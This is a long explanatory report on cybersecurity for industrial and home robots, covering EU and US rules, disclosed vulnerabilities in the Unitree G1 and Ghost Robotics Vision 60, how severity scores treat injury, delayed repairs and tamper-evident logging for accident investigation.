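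In 2026 the EU changed how it regulates AI in machinery without changing the Machinery Regulation's start date. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that are equivalent to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI, instead of applying the AI Act's full requirements directly to machinery. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that this should spare manufacturers two separate assessments, though how well it works will depend on requirements the Commission hasn't written yet.

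The dates for the Cyber Resilience Act come from Springlex's *Article 71 Entry into force and application*. Together, the main dates are:

| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| 1 August 2025 | Cybersecurity rules for certain radio equipment |
| 11 June 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: rules on the bodies that assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: reporting of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
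| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation, including protection against corruption |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| By 2 August 2028 | New requirements for high-risk AI in the Machinery Regulation |

For almost 11 months in 2027, robots entering the EU market will need protection against dangerous tampering, but the Cyber Resilience Act will not yet require their manufacturers to provide security updates. The rules that apply depend on when each individual robot first goes on the market, not when the manufacturer launched the model.

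### The position in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act. The industry association A3 adopts ISO 10218 as the American standard R15.06, and the 2025 edition of R15.06 incorporates the revised text. The standard is voluntary. OSHA has no regulation specifically for robots, but employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. OSHA can use an industry standard as evidence that a hazard is recognised, so the new cybersecurity clauses may gain some legal weight.

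Some security rules apply only to particular products or places. Since 2023, manufacturers of connected medical devices have had to give the Food and Drug Administration a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities when they apply for approval. California has required reasonable security features in connected devices since 2020. If people can log in to a device from outside a local network, the manufacturer can meet this requirement by giving each unit a unique password or by making the user set a new one before first use. A login shared by a whole fleet would probably not meet it. But the law concerns how a manufacturer equips a device for sale, so it does little for robots already in use.

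### Three robots compared

How much protection the law requires depends partly on the robot's age and where people use it. Each of these three robots could meet a safety standard and still be open to attack:

| Robot | Safety standard it could meet | How it could still be open to attack | EU security rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New factory arm | ISO 10218:2025 | The integrator adds a remote service link that bypasses the firewall | Machinery Regulation from January 2027; Cyber Resilience Act from December 2027 |
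| Ten-year-old arm newly put online | ISO 10218:2011 | Its controller has old software and passwords that nobody expected to face a network | Mainly the employer's duty to provide safe equipment; the manufacturer must report attacks it knows of |
| Home humanoid | ISO 13482, at least in part | A stranger takes control over Bluetooth or through the cloud service | Radio and consumer safety rules now; Cyber Resilience Act from December 2027; Machinery Regulation uncertain |

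#### The new factory arm

Suppose a manufacturer delivers an arm in December 2026 and an integrator finishes the installation around it in March 2027. The arm reached the market under the old directive, but the installation is a new machine and has to meet the new regulation. The integrator must show that the arm's controller is protected against corruption, even though the manufacturer did not have to provide that protection. The integrator would benefit from asking for evidence of it before ordering the arm.

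After that, the main weakness is the division of responsibility. The manufacturer may assume that the integrator will separate the networks, while the integrator assumes that the arm's built-in security is sufficient. A written list of who protects which safety function would prevent this more reliably than a second certificate.

#### The old arm

The new machinery rules do not apply retroactively to an arm that has been in a factory since 2016. Its owner would take on a manufacturer's duties only by making a "substantial modification". Under the Machinery Regulation, this is a change that the manufacturer did not foresee and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong.

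Connecting the arm to a network could increase the risk without meeting the last condition. A firewall might count as a protective device, since it reduces the risk of injury, but installing one rarely changes the safety control system. In most cases, the owner could therefore put the arm online without becoming its legal manufacturer.

The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't close this gap. *CRA reporting obligations*, by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, explains that products sold before 11 December 2027 generally come under the Act only if somebody substantially modifies them after that date. The reporting duty is an exception and applies to these older products even after the manufacturer stops supporting them. But the manufacturer does not have to search its old products for flaws, and reporting to the authorities does not oblige it to repair a robot arm that is out of support.

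Most of the responsibility therefore falls on the employer. Separate EU rules require employers to keep work equipment safe and to inspect it after modifications that could make it dangerous. If the arm has a fence and wired stops, the owner may need to do little more than confirm that software cannot bypass them. If it depends on stored speed or force limits, the owner should put it in its own protected zone before connecting it, or leave it offline.

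#### The home humanoid

It isn't clear which law covers a humanoid that does housework. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. A humanoid with Wi-Fi is radio equipment, and a manufacturer could argue that a machine for washing dishes and folding laundry is a household appliance. If authorities agreed, the regulation's rules on protection against corruption would not apply to the humanoid, although it could injure somebody more seriously than most appliances can.

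The cybersecurity rules for radio equipment have different aims, which Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2025) lists as protecting networks, protecting personal data and privacy, and preventing fraud. The rules could still make the robot harder to take over, since a login that protects its camera may also stop an attacker from controlling its arms. CAICT's *EU* reports that the Commission will replace these rules from 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full.

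Until then, the EU's General Product Safety Regulation is probably the best legal safeguard against an attack that could injure someone at home. Where more specific EU safety rules don't cover a risk, it requires the assessment of a consumer product to consider which cybersecurity features are needed to stop outside interference from making it unsafe. The regulation doesn't specify those features, and no harmonised standard yet explains what they should be for a humanoid that can fall on a child.

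### Flexible rules or strict ones

Flexible rules suit machines as different as a fenced arm and a surgical robot. The Machinery Regulation's requirements apply only where the corresponding hazard exists, so a manufacturer does not have to add encryption to an arm that nobody can reach. A law that named a particular technique could also become outdated sooner than the robots it covers, and a rule requiring a login for every control would make emergency stops more dangerous.

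CECIMO, the European machine tool association, and its co-signatories asked the EU in *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026) to delay the corruption requirements and the five-year log until 11 December 2027. They pointed out that the standards were late, that authorities might interpret the rules differently, and that manufacturers would face two rounds of compliance in less than a year.

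They estimated the cost at more than €1 million for each platform architecture, the common design behind a range of machines. The items they list add up to €1.33 million, of which €1.2 million pays for six full-time staff over two years. This would be €133 per robot for a manufacturer that sells 10,000 robots on one platform, but €13,300 per robot for one that sells 100. The concern about small manufacturers is therefore justified even if the estimate is somewhat high.

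The case for delay is weaker than the case for simpler rules. CECIMO also estimates that duplicated requirements cost certain manufacturers €5 million, but adds that 70% of this is "generic and unavoidable". If so, aligning the dates could save at most about €1.5 million. The figures come from the signatories' members, who have an interest in a later deadline.

The European Trade Union Confederation, which represents 45 million workers, opposed the delay. It argued that manufacturers had known about the requirements for years and that those who had not prepared would not necessarily use extra time to do so. It also said that buyers would find it hard to tell which machines sold in 2027 had protection against corruption, and that the Cyber Resilience Act does not fully cover the same requirements.

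ETUC overstates the law when it writes that a remotely accessible machine must be free of security vulnerabilities. The Machinery Regulation requires adequate protection, and no manufacturer could prove that a complex robot has no vulnerabilities. But the union's point about buyers is strong. A factory owner can see whether an arm has a fence but not whether its safety settings accept unsigned changes, and the workers beside the arm bear the risk if they do. The EU has kept the January date.

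The more convincing approach is to strictly require a few results and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. A rule that no unauthenticated network message may change a safety setting would apply equally well to a fenced arm, a warehouse platform and a humanoid. A small manufacturer could meet it with a key switch, and a large one with signed settings. Inspectors could test both, whereas a requirement that relies on a word like "adequate" is difficult to test.

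## Testing, repairing and investigating robots in use

A robot that meets its security requirements when it is installed may not meet them a year later. Someone may have changed a setting or added a remote service link, or a researcher may have found a flaw in its software. The owner has to keep testing the safety functions and repairing flaws for as long as the robot is in use. After an accident, the owner also needs to be able to find out whether somebody caused it on purpose.

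### Testing a safety function against an attacker

An ordinary safety test checks that a function works when needed. The tester presses the stop button or puts a test object in the protective field, and measures how long the robot takes to stop. A security test checks that an attacker can't keep the function from working. For example, the tester tries to resize a protective field from the factory network, then repeats the ordinary test. The robot passes if it rejects the change or goes to its safe state, and still stops within its time limit.

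Ordinary test plans rarely include such attempts. According to The Robot Report's *VicOne releases free NVIDIA Isaac Sim cybersecurity extension* (2026), the security company VicOne argues that an attack can cause conditions that conventional test plans don't cover, even if the manufacturer has invested heavily in safety. Robots that interpret images or speech are especially hard to cover because misleading images or sounds can redirect them, as another article in The Robot Report points out, and a test of the camera alone would find nothing wrong.

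Testers can do much of the work while the robot stands still. Mayoral-Vilches assessed the Unitree G1 by static analysis (examining programs without running them), by observing the running system and by examining its encryption. *Introducing the Robot Security Framework (RSF)* (Mayoral Vilches, Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues, 2018) proposed a standard procedure for such assessments, which would make different testers' results easier to compare.

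Tests that could make the robot move are more dangerous than ordinary safety tests, because the tester is trying to disable the very function that protects people. A careful team would go through these stages:

1. Simulate the attack's effect on a model of the robot.
2. Try the attack on the real controllers with the motors disconnected.
3. Repeat it on the complete robot at reduced speed and force, in an empty fenced area. The team needs a wired stop that does not depend on the function under test, and a separate network so that no test message reaches another robot.
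4. Restore the approved software and settings, and pass the ordinary safety tests again before anyone works near the robot.

For the first stage, VicOne offers a free extension to Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator. Developers load their own robot and its task, choose an attack scenario such as a manipulated image or a hijacked command, and see whether the robot strays from its task or permitted area. They can repeat the scenario after every software change. VicOne also sells a fuller version, so it benefits if manufacturers think they need such tests.

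A simulation can show what a robot would do with a false field size, but not whether the real safety controller would accept one. The second stage tests this without moving the robot.

A test at reduced speed can confirm that the stop still triggers, but it provides little evidence that the robot would stop in time at full speed. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so a robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 centimetres to stop from 1.0 metre per second, but only about 1.6 centimetres from 0.25 metres per second. The team therefore has to test stopping at full speed separately, with nobody in the area.

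### What a passed test does not prove

A passed test means that particular people did not defeat a particular version of the robot in a limited time. The G1 shows how much one assessment can leave for others to find. Mayoral-Vilches published an assessment of it in September 2025, and in the same month other researchers disclosed a flaw that let someone take over the robot by Bluetooth. Less than a year later, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more flaws after about three months of work.

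VicOne's exercise at DEF CON in August 2026 also illustrates the problem. According to The Robot Report, 16 teams recorded 25 successful solutions and solved every core challenge at least once, except an advanced one involving cryptography and a device's built-in software. That challenge may have been secure, or the teams may only have needed more time than a conference allows.

An owner can't calculate a failure rate from security test results, since the next attacker may try something different. A test report is more useful if it lists the software version, the network layout and the attacks tried, so that the owner can tell when it is out of date. Adding a remote connection is as good a reason to retest the robot as updating its software.

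### The Unitree G1: repaired, but not verified

People who find a flaw usually tell the manufacturer privately and publish later, which gives the manufacturer time to repair it. This practice is called coordinated disclosure. It worked fairly well for Laflamme's two flaws in the EDU version of the G1:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| May | Laflamme finds a weakness in Unitree's cloud service that helps an attacker take over a robot by Bluetooth |
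| July to early August | Unitree corrects the cloud service |
| 6 August | Unitree pays Laflamme a reward of $5,000 |
| 27 August | Laflamme publishes the flaws |
| 1 September | Unitree releases firmware 1.5.5.0, which reportedly blocks the attack |
| 4 December | Laflamme is still reported not to have checked the new firmware |

Either flaw could give an attacker complete control of the computer that moves the robot. One required access to the robot's network, and the other required only Bluetooth range. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Laflamme's warning that an attacker could disable collision detection on a machine weighing about 90 pounds (41 kilograms). A compromised G1 could also pass the attack to another nearby. Laflamme tested this with only two robots in one room, so nobody knows how far the attack would spread through a warehouse.

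The cloud repair reached every owner at once, but it only partly blocked the attack route. The Hacker News reported that after the repair, an attacker using that route needed either an account linked to the particular robot or secret key material obtained earlier. The repair could not take back keys that somebody already had, and it did not remove the weaknesses in the robot's own software, which is why the firmware update matters.

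No one appears to have publicly and independently confirmed that firmware 1.5.5.0 works. At the end of August, The Hacker News could not find a verified fixed version in any guidance from Unitree and had asked the company for one. The official vulnerability record, last changed on 8 September, still gave no fixed version, according to HOL (2026), a site that collects such records. The account of the new firmware comes from Modern Robotics & A.I., which attributes it to Laflamme. Owners should install the update because older versions are known to be vulnerable, but until someone has tested it, they should also keep strangers out of Bluetooth range and off the robot's network.

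Laflamme praised Unitree's cooperation, which contrasts with earlier cases. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes the Bluetooth flaw disclosed in September 2025, which Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found in two humanoid and two four-legged models. According to BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree robots*, they had been trying to report it since the spring, and it was still unrepaired when they published.

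In early 2026 the security group AHA! published another of Makris's findings without telling Unitree first. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) gives "past hostility" to such reports as the reason. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, someone could alter a firmware update and the robot would still trust it. The flaw appeared to affect all of Unitree's products as of 26 February 2026. If Unitree has not corrected it, owners who install a repair from an unofficial source may be installing something more harmful than the flaw they wanted to fix.

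### The Vision 60: two advisories and no listed repair

The Spanish institute INCIBE published three flaws in Ghost Robotics' four-legged Vision 60 on 17 October 2025, and three more on 27 July 2026:

| Published | Access an attacker needs | Consequence | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Remote, by Wi-Fi or mobile network | Full control in place of the operator | 9.2 |
| October 2025 | A connection through one of the robot's ports | All the robot's data visible | 8.7 |
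| October 2025 | The robot's Wi-Fi, though scored as physical access | Full control, with possible damage to the robot or its surroundings | 7.0 |
| July 2026 | The robot's internal Wi-Fi, without a login | Control of cameras, sensors, movement and the emergency stop | 8.7 |
| July 2026 | A connection during an operator's session | Video and partial control, unnoticed by the operator | 7.7 |
| July 2026 | The local network | The operator loses control and cannot regain it | 8.7 |

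According to both advisories, no solution has been reported. One may still exist, because a manufacturer with military customers might send them updates without announcing it. The first advisory concerns version 0.27.2 of the robot and its app, and the second concerns version 5.5.0 of the app, so it is unclear from the published information whether the October flaws remain. INCIBE listed no known attacks using any of the six flaws.

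Publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers as well as owners. The case for publishing is strongest when owners can protect themselves without the manufacturer, as they partly can here. In *CVE-2025-41110*, the security company SentinelOne recommends changing all the Wi-Fi and login credentials, withdrawing the affected version of the app and isolating the robot's wireless network. These steps reduce the number of people who can reach the robot, but they don't add the missing login, so anyone who gets onto the internal network could still steer it. An owner who can't control that network should keep people away from the robot while it is switched on.

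The G1 and the Vision 60 differ in more than the speed of repair. Unitree could correct part of the G1's flaw centrally because the robot depends on a cloud service, and the company paid people to report flaws. The public record does not show when Ghost Robotics learned of the Vision 60's problems or how it responded, so the two companies' responses cannot be compared fairly.

### How severity scores treat injury

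The July 2026 flaw that exposes the Vision 60's movement and emergency stop has a CVSS score of 8.7 out of 10. To calculate the score, INCIBE rated the effects on the robot's confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, and the effects on anything beyond the robot as "none", although a stranger could steer the machine into someone. The other five flaws are also rated "none" for effects beyond the robot. The lowest-scoring flaw, at 7.0, is the only one whose description mentions physical damage.

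INCIBE was following the rules. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), published by the non-profit organisation that manages CVSS, has four groups of ratings, and the published score normally uses only the first:

| Group | Who fills it in | Can it record injury to people? | Does it affect the score? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | The manufacturer or an outside analyst | No | Yes |
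| Threat | The robot's owner | No; it covers known attacks and attack methods | Yes |
| Environmental | The robot's owner | Yes | Yes |
| Supplemental | The manufacturer or an outside analyst, if they wish | Yes | No |

An owner can rate the effects beyond the robot as "safety", a value that ranks above "high". FIRST says to use it when an attack could predictably cause at least a "marginal" injury as defined in IEC 61508. The word is misleading, because "marginal" there means major injuries to one or more people. "Critical" means one death, and "catastrophic" means several.

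This division makes sense because the danger depends on where the robot works. A security firm that runs a Vision 60 at night on an empty, fenced site might leave out the safety value. A firm that uses the same robot near crowds should include it, and would get a higher score for the same flaw. An owner can also lower a score if, for example, the robot is on an isolated network.

But the system relies on owners to do this work, and official records give them little help. NVD publishes base ratings but no environmental or supplemental ones. The optional safety field is undefined in GCVE's *CVE-2025-41108* (2025), the record of the most severe Vision 60 flaw. FIRST warns that a missing safety value does not mean there is no danger, but an owner who sorts a long list of flaws by score will not see that warning.

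CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of vulnerabilities, has a finer scale called *Safety Impact*, which covers injuries, effects on the operator, the machine and the environment, and financial harm. Any one condition is enough for the top grade, "catastrophic", including "multiple loss of life" or the total loss of the machine. Read literally, the scale gives wrecking a robot in an empty room the same grade as killing several people. Anyone who uses it for robots should therefore look at the injury rating by itself.

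The Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS) is an older attempt to solve the problem. Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues (2018), in *Towards an Open Standard for Assessing the Severity of Robot Security Vulnerabilities*, based it on CVSS 3.0, which had no way to score injury. One of their examples was a device that plugs into a car and has a weak default password. An attacker could use the device to crash the car, yet the vulnerability scored 7.6 under CVSS, or 8.8 if the analyst counted effects beyond the device.

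RVSS adds a rating for physical harm to people and surroundings, which the analyst must consider separately for each robot. It also takes into account how long ago someone first reported the flaw. It distinguishes between a robot's internal and external networks, and between several degrees of physical access.

The last change matters because of how CVSS 3.0 treats access. If the effects stay within the device, the score is, in simplified form:

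score = 8.22 × access × complexity × privileges × interaction + impact

The result is rounded up to one decimal place. One example in the paper is a flaw in small humanoids from the company Robotis that lets an attacker control them over a network. The attack is simple and needs no login or help from a user, so the three values after "access" are 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85. The impact is 5.18. With the paper's four values for access, the same flaw would score as follows:

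| Access the attacker needs | Value | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any network | 0.85 | 9.1 |
| Nearby or on the same network | 0.62 | 8.1 |
| Already on the device | 0.55 | 7.7 |
| Touching the device | 0.2 | 6.1 |

The low value for physical access is based on the assumption that the device is in a locked server room. Hundreds of people walk past a robot in a hotel lobby or hospital corridor every day, so the drop from 9.1 to 6.1 is too large for such a robot.

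Mayoral Vilches and colleagues worked for Alias Robotics and IOActive, which both sell security assessments. Their criticism of CVSS 3.0 was sound, but CVSS 4.0 has since addressed part of it. RVSS still has the advantage of including injury in its basic score, so the rating does not depend on extra work by the owner, but almost everybody uses CVSS, including the agencies that publish robot flaws.

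An owner can get most of the benefit of both by using the dependency list to group flaws by the safety function they affect, then comparing scores only within each group. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) gives one of the G1 flaws a score of 8.7, the same as the Vision 60 flaw that only exposes the robot's data. A flaw that lets someone disable collision detection should come first.

### Why repairs take so long

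About half of the known robot flaws have no confirmed fix, and available fixes may take months to reach the robots. One reason for the delay is lost production. If updating a robot arm takes 20 minutes and repeating its safety tests takes two hours, a factory with 60 arms would lose 140 hours of robot time to each update, and might prefer to wait for the next planned shutdown.

Most of that time goes into the tests, and skipping them would be dangerous. An update that closes a security flaw could also change how fast the robot reacts, which would invalidate earlier measurements of its stopping distance. If the update touches the safety program, the owner may need a specialist to approve the installation again. A separate safety controller is also useful here because, if it enforces its own limits and an update changes only the movement controller, the owner has much less to recheck.

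Old software makes repairs harder still. *Security of controlled manufacturing systems in the connected factory* (Pogliani, Quarta and colleagues, 2019) describes industrial robots as legacy systems that were not designed for a connected world and that factories can't quickly replace. Two years earlier, several of the same researchers presented their attack on the ABB arm at the Black Hat security conference. Their slides, *Breaking the Laws of Robotics*, note that parts of the arm accepted updates without checking a digital signature. The slides also list outdated programs, including encryption software, among the typical problems of the industrial routers that can connect robots to the internet. But they call manufacturers "very responsive", so slow repairs are not always the manufacturer's fault.

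Some manufacturers may discourage repairs. *Robot Teardown* (2021), by researchers from Alias Robotics, Trend Micro and the University of Klagenfurt, reports evidence of planned obsolescence in leading industrial robots that work beside people. The researchers got round the restrictions with minor fixes. An owner might want to do the same once official support ends, but an unofficial change to such a robot would need the same safety tests as an official one.

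Owners also have to believe that a repair is worth the trouble. In 2017 Quarta and colleagues asked 50 robot users about security and received 20 answers. Their questions included whether attacks on robots were a realistic threat, whether standard safety measures were too limiting and whether users had customised those measures. Customised protections also make repair harder, since the manufacturer can't test an update against changes it doesn't know about.

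The survey found that 30% of users had robots accessible from the internet and 76% had never had a professional security assessment, but both figures are very uncertain. If 30% means six people out of 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%, even if the 20 were a random sample. They probably weren't, because people interested in security may have been more willing to reply. The 76% can't be a share of exactly 20 people, so evidently fewer people answered some questions. Boing Boing's *Industrial robotics security is really, really terrible* (2017) quotes the researchers as writing that only a better survey would produce statistically significant results. The figures are also too old to describe factories in 2026.

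An owner who can't install a security update can still limit access to the robot. Putting an old arm behind a firewall, removing its remote service link or locking its programming switch takes less time than a full update and does not alter the safety program. The owner should record which flaw each measure protects against. Otherwise somebody may remove the firewall a few years later without knowing that the arm's safety depends on it.

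### Telling an attack from a fault

After an accident, rescuers have to free and treat the injured person before anyone tries to preserve evidence. The robot should then stay stopped and disconnected from its networks. Switching it off may erase data held only in memory, and reinstalling its software would destroy most of what an investigator needs. But if the robot is safe without power, nobody should keep it powered on just to save data.

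Few signs point to only one explanation:

| What the investigator finds | Why it may be an attack | What else could explain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A safety setting differs from the approved one | An intruder changed it | A technician changed it and kept no record |
| Several robots fail at about the same time | One person reached them all | A faulty update or a power disturbance |
| A program crashes repeatedly, or unknown devices connect by Bluetooth | Someone was trying to get in | An ordinary software error, or a visitor's phone |
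| A cable or joint is broken | False commands overloaded it | Wear |
| The operator denies giving a command | Someone else sent it | The operator is mistaken or afraid of blame |

The third row follows advice to G1 owners from CraftedSignal, a commercial security feed. It is weak evidence by itself, but it may help an investigator decide which hours of the records to read first.

Statistics can help with the second row. Take the earlier example of 1,000 mobile robots, each of which has a probability of 10⁻⁷ per hour that its person detection fails dangerously. Somewhere in the fleet, such a failure happens with a probability of 10⁻⁴ in any given hour. If failures are independent, the probability of two or more in the same hour is:

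(10⁻⁴)² / 2 = 5 × 10⁻⁹

With 4,000 working hours a year, that would happen about once in 50,000 years. Two such failures in one hour therefore almost certainly have a common cause, but the calculation can't show whether it was an intruder or a bad update. To find out, the investigator has to compare the software on the robots with the manufacturer's original.

A broken part does not prove that a failure was accidental. In the Raven II experiments, false commands sometimes broke the robot's cables, and an investigator who saw only a broken cable might have blamed wear.

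Witnesses can give honest but mistaken accounts of what a robot did. The altered pendant in the ABB experiment showed the motors off while they were on, so an operator may accurately remember what the screen displayed, but that memory is poor evidence of what the arm was doing. On the Vision 60, one of the 2026 flaws lets a second person join the operator's session unnoticed. An operator who says "I didn't touch it" could be telling the truth even if the robot's records contain only one session.

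### Records that must survive an intruder

An investigator needs records that somebody in control of the robot could not have rewritten:

| Record | Question it answers | Where a copy should be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Versions and checksums of the safety software and settings | Was the robot running what the engineer had approved? | With the safety engineer |
| Every change to them, with time and person | Who changed what, and when? | On a separate computer |
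| Commands and the key or account behind each | Did the operator send this command? | On a separate computer |
| Sensor readings and motor positions just before a stop | What did the robot measure, and how did it move? | In the safety controller |
| Stops, restarts and rejected messages | Did the safety function react? | In the safety controller |
| Network and Bluetooth connections | Who could reach the robot at the time? | In the network equipment |

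The safety controller's records are particularly valuable if an intruder in the movement controller can't change them. Shah's list of challenges includes tamper-resistant logs for this reason, and EU law will require some of these records for new machines. FIRST treats poor logging as a security flaw in itself if it lets a user deny having taken a critical action, which CVSS counts as a loss of integrity.

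A common way to reveal tampering is to link the entries mathematically. For each entry, the log stores a check value calculated from the entry and the check value before it:

cₙ = H(cₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

H is a cryptographic hash function, which turns any data into a short value that changes unpredictably if even one character changes. If someone alters or deletes entry 500, the check values from that point on no longer match. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate all of them, so the robot should regularly send the latest value to a separate computer. If it does so every 10 seconds, an intruder can rewrite at most the last 10 seconds of entries without causing a mismatch.

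The log also has to be detailed enough to capture very short events. The Raven II's arms jumped within a few milliseconds, so a log with ten readings a second could miss the false command. Recording 50 values 1,000 times a second, at 4 bytes each, takes 200 kilobytes a second, or 12 megabytes a minute. A robot could easily keep the last few minutes in memory and save them permanently whenever it stops. The clocks of the robot, the network equipment and any cameras have to agree. If they differ by two seconds, the investigator may not be able to tell whether a command came before or after the person entered the field.

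Linked check values show that nobody has changed a log entry since it was stored, but they don't show that the entry was true. If an attacker falsifies a scanner's readings on their way to the controller, the log will preserve the false readings. To check the readings, the investigator needs a source that does not share the same cable or computer, such as a security camera or an independent encoder.

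Sometimes the evidence will not show whether a fault or an attack caused the problem. The owner then has to address both possibilities before the robot runs again. A technician who mistakes an attack for a fault will replace a working part and leave the intruder's access in place. If the owner instead assumes that a faulty robot was attacked, they will change every password and put a robot with a failing scanner back to work. The owner should therefore test the hardware, restore the approved software and settings from a trusted copy, replace the credentials, and repeat the safety and security tests.
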